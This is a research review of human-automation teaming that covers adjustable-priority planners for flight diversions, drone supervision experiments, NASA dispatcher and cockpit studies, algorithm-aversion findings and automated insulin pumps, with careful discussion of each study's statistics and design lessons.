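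Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. In their account, the pilots rejected a plan because of one fault instead of comparing the two plans as a whole. The display made this easy because it clearly showed the turbulence on the western route but gave no measure of how uncertain the weather was around the eastern route.

The pilots had the weighting control they needed, and it produced a better route. Some of them had that route on the screen and still chose the worse one. Letting operators change the planner's priorities does not ensure that they will recognise the better answer when it appears.

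The numbers are small, though, and Layton and colleagues gave no significance test for the choices in the third case. By an exact test, a split at least as uneven as four against one would occur about 30% of the time if the designs had made no difference. The evidence for an effect of early suggestions comes as much from the recorded reasoning and the clear differences in the first case as from these counts.

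Sketching did not guarantee a good plan either. One sketcher reached the eastern route without any suggestion, by choosing each point separately and never comparing east with west. Another went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Keeping people busy with the details protected some of them from the computer's error, but it also left them open to mistakes of their own.

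In the fourth case, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, pilots disagreed about how to avoid an isolated storm near Dallas. Seventeen passed north of it, ten passed south, and three kept to the original route. The southern route took three more minutes and used about 2% more fuel, but it kept the aircraft out of the storm's path. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. A fixed set of weights would have chosen the same route for every pilot, whereas they argued that pilots need tools to explore their own alternatives.

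In a 1997 paper covering 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots, Smith and colleagues concluded that a recommendation that arrives early in a person's own evaluation can affect how she assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. The usual safeguard against brittle automation is to leave the final decision to a person, but her decision is a weaker check than it appears if the automation has already shaped her view of the problem.

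Layton and colleagues suggested, but did not test, having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm so that the pilot has to choose between them. They expected this to make people look at the critical data, but warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

### Criticising a plan instead of proposing one

Their other suggestion was an alert for any route that passed too close to a developing problem. With such an alert, the computer responds after the operator has made a plan, as in a critiquing system, where it checks her proposed solution and points out possible mistakes.

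Stephanie Guerlain, Smith and others later tested critiquing on a different task, in which hospital laboratory staff identify antibodies in a patient's blood. The program checked their work at each step and displayed a criticism when it detected a possible error. Staff who received these criticisms made fewer mistakes than staff who used the same program with the criticisms switched off. This result supports critiquing for trained people following a well-defined procedure, but it doesn't show how well critiquing would work in a cockpit.

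In the diversion, the dispatcher might choose C because it has a heart unit and is closer than B. The program would then warn her about the thunderstorms near the approach, so she would still benefit from its weather data without having been biased towards A at the start.

Critiquing has its own weakness, because the program can object only to what it can assess. A program that treated forecasts as certain would not have objected to the route between the storm cells. The operator may also take a lack of objections as approval. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some pilots who already had an airport in mind felt their choice was confirmed when the display showed no warning colours for it. A critiquing system should therefore show the operator which checks it made, so that a route it could not fully assess doesn't look like one that passed.

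She also has to produce a plan before she gets any help. With a passenger in cardiac arrest, she may not want to spend two minutes on that.

### Help before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid that delay by providing some of the help earlier. During a normal flight, pilots already think about where they could land, and the team built a tablet display that gives them "continuous support" in doing so. It lists the surrounding airports and marks possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. When the pilot selects a type of emergency, the markings change to match. For example, a crosswind that is harmless with two engines may be marked red when one fails.

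The team compared four versions of the display, with eight pilots using each. The first gave continuous support but never recommended an airport. The second appeared only in an emergency and recommended up to three airports. The third gave continuous support and added recommendations in an emergency. The fourth was a plain table of the same airport data. Each pilot flew alone in a simulator and faced three situations.

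In the situation designed to expose a weakness, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, a common alternative with good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would divert there too, and Hanover was filling up. The system did not factor in traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

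| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |
| Continuous support only | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations alone and the plain table was statistically significant, so the order of the middle two means little. Even so, the result resembles the Cheyenne case in that a plausible answer came first and the missing factor was not on the screen. Three pilots set the recommendations aside and thought for themselves, and two of them were the only pilots in their group who considered the traffic.

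Continuous support also influenced pilots. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots considered the runways safe but found the colour hard to ignore, and some turned towards Hanover. A designer who removes the ranked list but keeps the red markings still gives the operator a kind of recommendation.

After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations, continuous support, or both decided about 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than pilots with the plain table, but recommendations alone were no faster than continuous support alone. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both aids decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Many pilots with both aids had already chosen Casablanca for an urgent diversion, so they only had to check that the recommendation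 matched their plan, while pilots without that preparation had to evaluate it from the beginning.

Preparation helped pilots less when they faced an emergency they had not prepared for. While they dealt with the failed engine, the aircraft kept moving, and they had to reorient themselves. When Hamburg closed, they had plenty of time and needed somewhere convenient to land, but they had mostly been thinking about where to land quickly.

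Pilots who received recommendations could also edit the criteria behind them, such as the fuel they wanted left on landing. The researchers observed pilots doing this in only five of 48 decisions, though they may have missed some cases. Some pilots disagreed with the preset criteria. Others wondered why their favourite airport was not on the list, and relaxed criteria to try to make it appear. Those who succeeded took this as confirmation that they had been right.

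A danger with any adjustable planner is that an operator can keep moving the weights until it ranks her plan first. That ranking is then no evidence that her plan is good. One pilot, however, could not get his airport onto the list whatever he changed, and this made him reconsider. The planner could make it easier to recognise when an operator has forced a result by reporting how far she had to move the weights from the preset before her choice came first.

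### Stating intentions

HAIKU, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025, looked for better terms for pilots and automation to communicate in. With its cockpit assistant, the pilot chooses among broad "intentions" instead of adjusting distances or fuel. In *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024) describe these intentions as high-level ideas that the pilot and the assistant share, and hope they will make decisions better and faster.

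Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, describe an assistant that helps a crew change route or destination because of weather. The pilot sets priorities by selecting a position on a triangle whose corners are passenger comfort, airline profitability and the pilot's own "cognitive comfort", meaning how much mental effort the plan will demand. A position near the passenger comfort corner, on the side that leads to profitability, puts passenger comfort first, profitability second and cognitive comfort last. The assistant then proposes routes and shows how well each serves the three goals.

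The screen shows safety as a grey bar, separate from the triangle and fixed at 100%, because every proposed route has to meet the safety requirements. This keeps a pilot from trading safety for profit, but the bar could mislead, because two routes that meet the minimum requirements would both show 100% even if one had much more fuel to spare.

The team asked six airline pilots to talk through a mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather. They tried three levels of assistance:

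- Decision support offered three routes that served the pilot's main intention.
- Cooperative assistance offered a single route for minor threats, and otherwise worked like decision support.
- Collaborative assistance offered two routes. One spread the losses on the other two intentions as evenly as possible, while the other weighed those losses against the gain on the main intention.

Pilots tended to prefer decision support, which offered three routes. They decided fastest with cooperative assistance. Hentati and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of alternatives, and pilots may sometimes have accepted the route only because it was offered. These findings are preliminary because the study used six pilots and a mock-up, with no time pressure. In 2024 the team planned to test a final version in a high-fidelity simulator.

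The pilots easily understood passenger comfort and profitability but had trouble with cognitive comfort. Hentati and colleagues recommend training in the model behind each intention. A designer can use a simpler test: can an operator predict how the route will change when she moves towards a corner of the triangle? If she can't, the designer should rename or remove the control.

### Choices the designer has to settle

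These studies show which decisions a designer should make deliberately, but they don't identify a single best design. Most of the recommendations below are design judgements that nobody has yet compared directly in an experiment.

If there is time, the operator should go first, either by entering her main priority or by naming a provisional airport before the planner shows its ranking. Pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study proposed both arrangements. One compared naming an airport first with good practice in the cockpit, where a captain who announces his own choice first may hear only agreement from the first officer. In an urgent case, the planner should show its ranking at once, preferably to someone who has already used the display during the normal part of the flight.

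When the operator tries new weights in a what-if query, the preview should show the old and new first choices side by side, with what gets better and what gets worse. For example, if the dispatcher raises the weight on medical care, she should see that airport B replaces airport A, that the patient will spend 20 more minutes in the air, and that B has a specialist heart unit. The preview should describe both airports on the same factors, because the Cheyenne pilots rejected one route for a visible fault and accepted another whose fault they couldn't see. It should also mark anything the planner has not assessed.

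The designer must then decide how long the new weights last. They should persist through recalculation during the same emergency, or the next weather update may rank A first again without anyone requesting it. They should reset before the next flight, because its passenger may be the one with the deep cut. A changed fact, unlike a changed priority, should apply to every flight for as long as it is true, such as when the heart unit near B has closed for the night. The screen should show when any weight differs from its preset value, particularly if another dispatcher may take over the shift.

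Until the operator sends the route, one button can undo a change by restoring the previous weights and ranking. Once the aircraft has turned, the button can still restore the weights, but the planner has to rank the airports again from the aircraft's current position and fuel instead of bringing back the old list. Suppose airport A was 15 minutes away and the aircraft has flown towards airport B for ten minutes. If B lies in the opposite direction, A and B are now each about 25 minutes away.

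Finally, the operator may not answer. NASA's station alerts the ground operator if a pilot fails to acknowledge a cockpit alert, and a similar safeguard should cover an operator who fails to respond. If the dispatcher does not respond to a proposed diversion, the planner can alert the captain or a second dispatcher while the aircraft continues on the last route the crew agreed to. The planner should not treat the dispatcher's silence as consent to new priorities.

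Continuing is safe only for a while, however. An aircraft with a sick passenger will eventually fly past A, and one that is short of fuel will lose its options one after another. The designer and the operators therefore have to agree beforehand what the automation may do alone, and when. The time limit should depend on the situation rather than on a fixed countdown. If the aircraft has six minutes before it can no longer reach A with the required fuel reserve, the dispatcher should see that figure next to the ranking, and the alert should reach a second person early enough for them to make the decision themselves.

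## What experiments with adjustable planners found

Only a few researchers have tested adjustable planners with operators. Their studies used simulated missions or flights and had 6 to 30 participants. The researchers measured opinion (what operators think of the planner and of their own work), situation awareness, workload, and outcome (how well the mission or flight went). A gain in one doesn't imply a gain in another. For example, sliders may make a dispatcher more confident in her choice of airport without changing which airport she chooses.

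### Thirty operators and four unmanned vehicles

In an early experiment with a simulator for unmanned vehicles, a planner with fixed weights frustrated about 35% of participants. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Clare then added adjustable weights to the simulator and tested them on 30 students and researchers with an average age of 21, one of whom had military experience.

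Each participant supervised two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles had to find ten moving targets, track them, and destroy the hostile ones when the orders allowed it. The planner proposed schedules, while the participant identified targets, accepted or changed the schedules, answered messages and approved every attack. Ten people used each version of the planner:

- **Fixed weights:** the planner tried to complete as many tasks as possible, counting important ones more, and the operator could not change this.
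- **One priority:** the operator chose one of five factors at a time, such as covering new ground, tracking targets or saving fuel.
- **Any combination:** the operator could switch on any of the five factors together, all with equal weight.

Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with new orders every five minutes. In the mission with changing orders, participants first had to search for new targets. The orders changed to searching two particular areas after five minutes, to close tracking after ten, and to destroying every hostile target after fifteen. Attacks were banned for the first ten minutes.

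| Kind of evidence | Average result | Fixed weights | One priority | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Targets found, constant orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Outcome | Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Outcome | Area covered, changing orders | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Outcome | Time targets were tracked, changing orders | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Awareness | Questions answered correctly, changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |
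| Workload | Time spent busy, changing orders | 44.9% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Opinion | Own performance out of 5, changing orders | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Clare and colleagues found no good evidence that adjustable weights improved overall mission performance. The difference between the versions was not significant, though ten people per version is too few to rule out a moderate one.

The largest gap in outcomes came with constant orders, when the fixed-weights group found 72% of the targets and the other two groups found 84% and 87%. With changing orders, when adjustable weights should have helped most, all three groups found about 90%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant in the overall test, so the gap may be due to chance.

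The fixed-weights group improved from 72% to 90% without gaining any control over the planner. Clare suggests the new orders may have guided people or reminded them of their goals. He also says the targets in that mission may have been easier to find.

Operators limited to one priority did better at the start of the changing mission, when their orders were to look for new targets. They found an average of 7.0 targets in the first five minutes, compared with 5.8 for operators with fixed weights and 5.9 for those who could combine priorities. Clare and colleagues think that a single priority kept the whole plan focused on the search. But the latter group could also have selected only that priority, so the advantage may have come from being required to choose just one. The advantage had disappeared by the end of the mission.

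The one-priority version was also the only one whose operators violated their orders. Three of its ten operators destroyed a hostile target while attacks were forbidden, even though they had to approve each attack.

Operators who could select only one priority at a time changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 changes for operators who could combine priorities. An operator who wants to both search and track has to keep switching if she can select only one. Clare and colleagues suspect that the switching made errors more likely, but they could not rule out inexperience, poor training or other design faults. Even if the three versions were equally prone to violations, three violators would all come from the same group by chance about 9% of the time.

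### Awareness and confidence

Clare measured awareness partly by sending operators questions about the mission. In the changing mission, operators who could combine priorities answered 95% correctly, compared with 70% for operators with fixed weights. These scores are consistent with two questions per person, which would mean 19 correct answers out of 20 compared with 14 out of 20.

Operators also received intelligence about targets they had marked as unknown, and had to relabel them as hostile or friendly. In the changing mission, the combination group relabelled 90% correctly, compared with 47% for the fixed-weights group. An operator who has to choose the planner's priorities has a reason to keep track of the orders and the map, which could explain both results.

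The evidence on workload is mixed, but the extra control did not visibly overload anyone. The versions did not differ significantly in how long operators were busy or how busy they felt. Operators with combinations answered an early message in 8.8 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for those with fixed weights. Clare and colleagues took the faster reply as a sign of spare mental capacity.

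The awareness results are weaker than they appear because Clare ran many tests. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Clare estimated that he had run about 36 tests, so about two would probably meet this threshold even if the versions had identical effects. Correcting for this lowers the threshold to 0.14%. The probabilities for the overall differences in answers and relabelling were 4.6% and 0.6%, so neither difference is significant after this correction.

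The difference in how operators rated their own performance does meet the stricter threshold, at less than 0.1%. Clare says the difference in confidence does too, but its overall comparison came to 0.2%, just above the threshold. Several of the tests, including those on awareness and self-ratings, also treated the 60 missions as coming from 60 different people, when each person contributed two. This makes the differences look more certain than they are.

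A fault in the simulator also affected the comparison. The planner with fixed weights kept proposing attacks while they were banned. The button for refusing an attack also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten operators using this planner pressed the button at least once, nine of them at least twice, and many never restored the labels.

Clare therefore left this group out when he compared the number of targets destroyed in the changing mission. But the unwanted windows may also have slowed the group's replies to messages, and the changed labels may have confused its operators. These problems can't explain the whole difference in relabelling, because the group also scored lowest in the mission with constant orders, where operators had no reason to refuse attacks. It scored 40% in that mission, against 65% for the combination group.

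Operators who could use combinations rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other groups did, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's plans and performed no better on the mission measures. Each operator used only one version, so the ratings don't show which version a person would prefer after trying all three.

Some operators still felt they were working against the planner. One who used the combination version wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." About half of all participants wanted to assign particular vehicles to particular tasks, which no version allowed. Three of the 20 people with adjustable weights thought the planner favoured some factors even when all the selected weights were equal. Differences in the factors' scales could have caused this, but Clare did not establish the reason.

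### Did operators only choose better weights?

Clare and colleagues leave open whether the operators only chose better weights than the designers had, or achieved something the planner could not have achieved alone. The answer matters to designers because they can store better weights in advance as a preset if operators keep making the same change.

In the changing mission, orders arrived as text at fixed times, so a planner could have loaded suitable weights for each one without human input. If that planner found targets as quickly as the operators did, the benefit would come from having the right weights for each order. If the operators were still faster, they would probably be using information that the orders did not contain, such as a pattern in where the targets had appeared.

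Clare acknowledged that his comparison might be unfair, since fixed weights cannot follow changing orders. An adjustable planner could beat a fixed one when orders change and still be no better than one that switched presets by itself, which the experiment did not include. Clare proposed running many simulated missions to look for the best weights, but warned that "optimal" would be hard to define in a complex mission.

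In Clare's analysis of individual operators, those who changed the weights more often over the whole mission tended to cover more ground, while those who made more changes each time they opened the scheduling screen tended to cover less. Useful corrections might explain the first pattern and fiddling the second, but Clare tested ten possible predictors on a small group, so either pattern could be due to chance. Nobody assigned operators to make more or fewer changes, so neither pattern shows cause and effect.

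### Better scores without adjustable weights

The planning study by Forest and colleagues is even less favourable to adjustable weights, at least on its stated goals. Clare and colleagues report that the study's instructions encouraged its six participants to maximize the value of the targets and minimize mission time. By those measures, the best plans came from a version with fixed weights. The participants still rated the version that gave them the most control highest. They found adjusting the weights intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more.

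One reading is that the participants made the plans worse. A planner can compare far more schedules than a person can, so if its goals are correct, changing the weights can only move it away from the best plan. A participant might add weight to distance because shorter routes look tidy, without noticing how much target value the new plan gives up. Her higher trust would then be misplaced, because she would prefer a worse plan just for having helped make it.

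Alternatively, the participants may have had legitimate goals that the score left out. In discussions afterward, they confirmed that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered more than time and target value. Suppose one plan reaches targets worth 100 points in 40 minutes but will probably lose an aircraft, while another reaches targets worth 90 points in 45 minutes and will probably lose none. The first plan is better on both stated goals, but many commanders would choose the second.

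The scores can't show which reading is right, because they include only the goals in dispute. The participants' explanations are some evidence for the second reading, but people can find good reasons for a choice after making it. It would help to ask each participant, before any planning, how much target value she would give up to avoid losing an aircraft. If her final plan made roughly that trade, the weights had worked as she intended. If it gave up much more, she had probably made a mistake.

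Even a plan that matched the operator's intentions might not be acceptable. The commander may already have decided to accept the risk she is trying to reduce, in which case her change would go against the orders. An airline faces a similar question when it lets dispatchers adjust a diversion planner. A dispatcher who gives up fuel to reach a better hospital is probably using her authority properly, but one who gives up the patient's time to protect the next day's schedule may not be. The designer therefore has to settle whose priorities the weights represent before judging whether changing them improved a plan.

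### Six people at NASA's ground station

NASA's test of its ground station is closer to the diversion example, and its participants, four dispatchers and two airline pilots, did similar work in their jobs. They trained for about three and a half hours, then each worked through two 50-minute scenarios of about six diversions. In one scenario they had NASA's teamwork features, which included the weights with sliders, a table of the values behind each recommendation, and an electronic checklist. In the other they had the planner's ranked list and a paper checklist.

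Brandt and colleagues asked the participants to rate several statements from 1 to 9 after each scenario:

| Average rating | With teamwork features | Without them | Chance of a difference this large if the features had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that their own choices were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | 1% |
| Acceptability of the planner's recommendations | 6.67 | 5.33 | 12% |
| Confidence that the recommendations were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | 17% |
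| Willingness to rely on a recommendation without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | 41% |

Only the first difference was significant. Like the strongest opinion result in Clare's experiment, it concerns participants' confidence in their own choices and doesn't show that those choices were better. Participants were neutral about relying on the planner without hesitation, with or without the features, and one said that it still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

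The participants liked the weights, however. At the end, they agreed that the weights improved the planner's ability to handle unusual situations, with an average rating of 7.83, and rated them 8.33 for usefulness in diversion decisions. These ratings come closest to supporting the claim that adjustable weights make automation less brittle, but they are the opinions of six people who had used the feature for less than an hour. The participants liked the electronic checklist at least as much.

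Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, found that the same six people took an average of 101 seconds for each change of flight plan with the teamwork features, against 64 seconds without them. An airliner cruising at 450 knots covers almost 5 nautical miles in the extra 37 seconds. The delay may matter a great deal if there is a fire on board, though it matters little if the problem is bad weather at a destination two hours away.

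The participants spent some of the extra time reading. They looked at the planner for 54 seconds per change with the features and 28 seconds without them. When they had the features but left the sliders alone, they looked at it for 42 seconds, which was not significantly different from 28. They also tended to look less at the other displays, such as the flight instruments and airport charts. A useful table may have made those checks unnecessary, or participants may have stopped checking things they should have checked.

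Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better decisions but do not answer the question. The study did not score the quality of each diversion. They do report that workload was lower with the features, even though decisions took longer.

The use of the sliders depended on the event:

| Event | Participants who adjusted a weight | What they adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in a lavatory | 5 of 6 | Distance |
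| Bad weather at the destination | 2 of 6 | Distance or arrival time |
| Fire in a wheel well | 1 of 6 | Arrival time |
| Medical emergency | 1 of 6 | Distance and arrival time |

For the lavatory fire, five of the six participants changed the same weight, which suggests that the preset was wrong for that event. This is a practical example of the question that Clare and colleagues left open. NASA could build the change into the preset instead of relying on every future operator to make it. The sliders would still have been useful, because the problem showed up in the record of how people moved them.

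By contrast, only one participant adjusted the weights for the medical emergency. The stored weights may have suited that passenger, or participants may have stopped once they found an acceptable airport on the list. The counts don't show which explanation is correct, or how a dispatcher would respond to a passenger whose needs clearly didn't match the stored weights.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of adjustable weights, because the sliders, the table and the electronic checklist appeared together. The table could have raised confidence by itself, and the checklist could have reduced workload even if nobody had touched a slider. The scenarios may also have differed in whether they showed the planner's written reasons. In their accounts of the study, Brandt and colleagues describe the reasons as visible in both scenarios, while Strybel and colleagues show them only in the scenario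 with the teamwork features.

A version with the table and checklist but fixed weights would have helped to separate these effects, but with only six participants, that comparison could have detected only a large difference.

### The same tools in a cockpit

NASA next put the tools on a tablet in a cockpit simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the teamwork features and three without them. Battiste and colleagues report that the pilots significantly preferred having the features, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ between the two conditions.

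The abstract of the same paper states that pilots reported a lower workload with the features. Both statements can be true if they answer different questions. A pilot may rate two flights as equally demanding and later say the tools made diversion decisions easier. But a designer who read only the abstract might expect a reduction in workload that the ratings did not show.

The pilots took almost the same time to deal with the emergencies in both conditions, so the delay seen with the ground station did not recur. They spent more time looking at the tablet and less on paper documents, as they would if an electronic checklist replaced a paper one.

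The pilots also made little use of the weights. Five of the 12 never moved the sliders, and two more moved them in only one scenario, so an average over all 12 is weak evidence of the effect of adjusting the weights. The pilots who tested Zhang and colleagues' diversion aid seldom edited its criteria either.

The sliders may have been useful even though the pilots seldom used them. If the presets are good, an operator should seldom need to change them, and a control for corner cases may be valuable even if she uses it only once a year. But the pilots had received little training on the tools, and some may not have known what a change would do. They suggested clearer labels for the points on the sliders.

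In the most serious emergencies, pilots often rejected the planner's top recommendation. With the teamwork features, only four of the 12 took it, and another four rejected every airport on the list. Without the features, six took the top recommendation and three rejected the whole list. These differences are too small to show that the features changed anyone's choice. Still, several pilots disagreed with the planner even when they had the sliders, and the sliders did not lead all of them to an airport they would accept.

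### Tests of other remedies

Pilots may prefer a new tool even if it does not improve their measured performance, whether or not it has adjustable weights. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) asked ten drone pilots to supervise four small drones on a simulated mission to map a wildfire. In half of the trials, an automated assistant displayed a changing risk score and recommended plays, such as sending a drone back to base when its battery drained too quickly. The pilots could ask why the assistant recommended a play and could change it, but they had no weights to adjust.

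Participants showed signs of preferring the version with the assistant, but Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant difference in performance, workload, awareness or trust. Workload was already low without the assistant, and trust averaged 4.33 out of 5, so the scenarios left little room for improvement on either measure. The team also described the study as exploratory. Still, its results are a reason not to treat the preferences in NASA's earlier studies as evidence about weights in particular.

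Changing the automation itself can have a more visible effect on outcomes. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people work with an automated pilot on a simulated search for enemy ships. The aircraft suffered damage if it flew within range of a ship's weapons. In one version, the operator had to set a new waypoint to steer the aircraft away from danger, while in the other, the automation avoided the ships' weapons by itself.

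Automatic avoidance reduced the damage, mainly when there were many ships, but missions took longer. Here the designers knew the hazard in advance and could measure it, so they could build in the response instead of asking an operator to set better priorities. When a limit is that clear, designers should usually make it a constraint.

The added protection was brittle too. In a few runs, the software could not find a safe path past the ships and continued into their range without warning the operators. Some operators did not notice in time to change course, even though they had a way to intervene, as the dispatcher does with her weights.

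Participants also appeared to be less aware of the situation when the automation avoided danger for them. With many ships, 44.4% passed the awareness question in that condition, compared with 70.3% when they had to avoid danger themselves. But the questions were different. Participants who avoided danger themselves had to say how many red targets had appeared, while those with the automation had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area. The second question may have been harder, which could explain some or all of the drop, so the result is weak support for the idea that operators lose awareness as automation takes on more of the work.

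### Why people like having control

People's preference for control can be useful if it leads them to use a good planner. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people to forecast students' test scores accurately. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of an imperfect statistical model that generally did better. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and their results improved because they used it more.

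The amount of control had little effect on people's willingness to use the model. In one of the experiments, people who could move a forecast by only two percentile points were about as willing to use the model as those who could move it by ten. This is useful for a designer who wants to allow small corrections without letting people override a better forecast. It also means that an operator's approval of a slider is poor evidence that the slider is useful, since people may welcome a control that barely affects the answer.

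However, these participants adjusted the model's answers, not its weights. In *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison and added a version in which people could influence the algorithm's set-up before it made its forecast. As before, people were more willing to use the algorithm when they could change its answer. Influence over the set-up had only a limited effect.

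Adjusting weights is closer to influencing the set-up, because the dispatcher changes the priorities and the planner then produces the ranking. If the same pattern holds for diversions, a dispatcher might be more willing to use a planner that also lets her edit the final route. She can see at once what an edit does, whereas changing a weight may leave the ranking unchanged. But forecasting for a small payment is very different from diverting an aircraft, and the experiment did not test professional operators.

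Willingness to use a planner improves the outcome only if the person and the planner do better together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This would happen if people sometimes overruled a more accurate system with a worse judgement.

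The average combines opposite effects. Adding the AI tended to improve the result further when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI alone was better. Combinations also did worse in tasks that involved choosing between options than in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Selecting a diversion airport is a choice between options, so this result is a reason not to assume that an operator's adjustments will help.

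Adjustable weighting is meant to leave the calculations to the planner and the priorities to the dispatcher. The meta-analysis did not examine that arrangement separately, so it is not a direct test.

Most such experiments also need a correct answer to score results against. In a diversion, that answer can depend on how much extra flying time a better hospital is worth, and people may reasonably disagree about that. Scoring against a trade-off fixed in advance would count the dispatcher's change of priorities as an error whenever she disagreed with that trade-off, as scoring against the stated goals did in the study by Forest and colleagues.

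## What systems in everyday use show

People with diabetes, remote assistants for driverless cars and radiotherapy planners all routinely guide automation without taking over from it. They have between a few seconds and several days to do so. The evidence from these systems covers far more use than the experiments with flight planners, but much of it comes from manufacturers or has no comparison group.

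### Insulin pumps

A person with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so she has to take it. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages organs over the years, while too much can lower it enough to leave her unconscious within hours. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a program that adjusts the flow of insulin every few minutes. Many are "hybrid" systems, whose users still have to program a dose with each meal, as *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains.

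The first hybrid system on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. Researchers usually judge such systems by time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 3.9 and 10 mmol/l (70 to 180 mg/dL). *New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises a three-month study in which time in range rose from 60% to 67% in 30 adolescents and from 69% to 74% in 94 adults. For the adults, that is a little over an hour a day. The study compared participants with their own earlier results rather than with a control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention trial participants receive.

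The 670G could stay in automatic mode only while its sensor readings seemed reliable. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, users had to check the sensor against a finger-prick blood test every 12 hours and whenever the pump requested it. A missed check, a gap in the readings or a long period of high glucose could end automatic mode. Automatic mode could also end after about four hours at the highest insulin rate the program allowed, or two and a half hours at the lowest, because either could mean that the sensor was wrong or that insulin was not reaching the body.

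The pump handed over control more gradually than an autopilot does when it disconnects. It first delivered a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes. If the user had not solved the problem by then, it returned to the hourly rates that she and her clinic had programmed.

Many users still stopped using automatic mode. Berget, Messer and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people who started on the 670G at a Colorado clinic. They spent about 66% of their time in automatic mode in the first month and 51% in the sixth, by which point 30% had stopped using it. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) found that a third of 79 users at Stanford had stopped within a year. Of those who stopped, 62% blamed problems with the sensor and 8% blamed sport. Both studies were observational and single-centre.

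Studies report the share of time in automatic mode more often than the number of exits, so it is hard to tell how often the pump handed over control. A user whose pump was in automatic mode 66% of the time might have had one long interruption a week or several short ones a day, which would be worse for her sleep. Either way, the 670G is evidence that handovers can fail users even with plenty of warning, if they happen often enough and usually require the same chore.

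### Targets and exercise settings

The 670G aimed for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL in everyone. Its successor, the 780G, lets the user choose a target between 100 and 120. At each step, the controller compares the sensor reading with the target, allows for insulin that is still working, and sets the next dose. Changing the target doesn't change the formula, so the target is not a weight. But choosing a target involves a trade-off, as choosing a weight does, because a lower target means less time with high glucose and, if everything else stays the same, a greater risk of going too low.

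Exercise makes muscles take up more glucose, so the same dose of insulin lowers blood glucose further. Both Medtronic pumps have a temporary target of 150 mg/dL for exercise. A reading of 140 is 20 above a target of 120, so the pump tends to give more insulin, but it is 10 below the temporary target, so the pump cuts back. Tandem's Control-IQ similarly raises its target range from 112.5–160 to 140–160 mg/dL.

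This exercise setting is a preset that the user has to turn on herself, because the sensor measures glucose and can't detect that she plans to go running at five. Clinicians generally advise raising the target one to two hours before exercise, since injected insulin keeps working for hours and can't be removed. A child who joins a football game at break time has missed that window. Changing the target then does little for the next half hour, so he needs to eat something.

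The pump doesn't show what effect a new target will have over the next three hours either. The user finds out by watching the graph and learns over several weeks what works for her.

Some 670G users wanted lower glucose than the fixed target allowed, so they entered carbohydrates they hadn't eaten, and the pump gave them more insulin. They entered false information because they could not change a priority, like the dispatcher who invents a closure at an airport she dislikes. The false entries go into the pump's meal record, which a user's clinic may later use to adjust doses.

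### How much of the improvement comes from the settings?

Newer systems do better. Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (2022), analysed data uploaded by 4,120 users in nine countries. On average, these users' glucose was in range about 76% of the time, and they spent about 94% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 51% for the Colorado group after six months. But the comparison is loose, because the Colorado users were young people, who tend to find diabetes hard to control, while the 780G users were of all ages and had chosen to upload their data. Most of the people who wrote the analysis worked for Medtronic.

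FLAIR, a randomised trial, gives a fairer comparison. Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues (2021) had 113 adolescents and young adults use the 670G and the newer system for 12 weeks each, in random order. Time in range was 57% at the start, 63% with the 670G and 67% with the newer system, while time with low glucose stayed similar. The extra four percentage points come to almost an hour a day. The newer system also produced fewer alerts.

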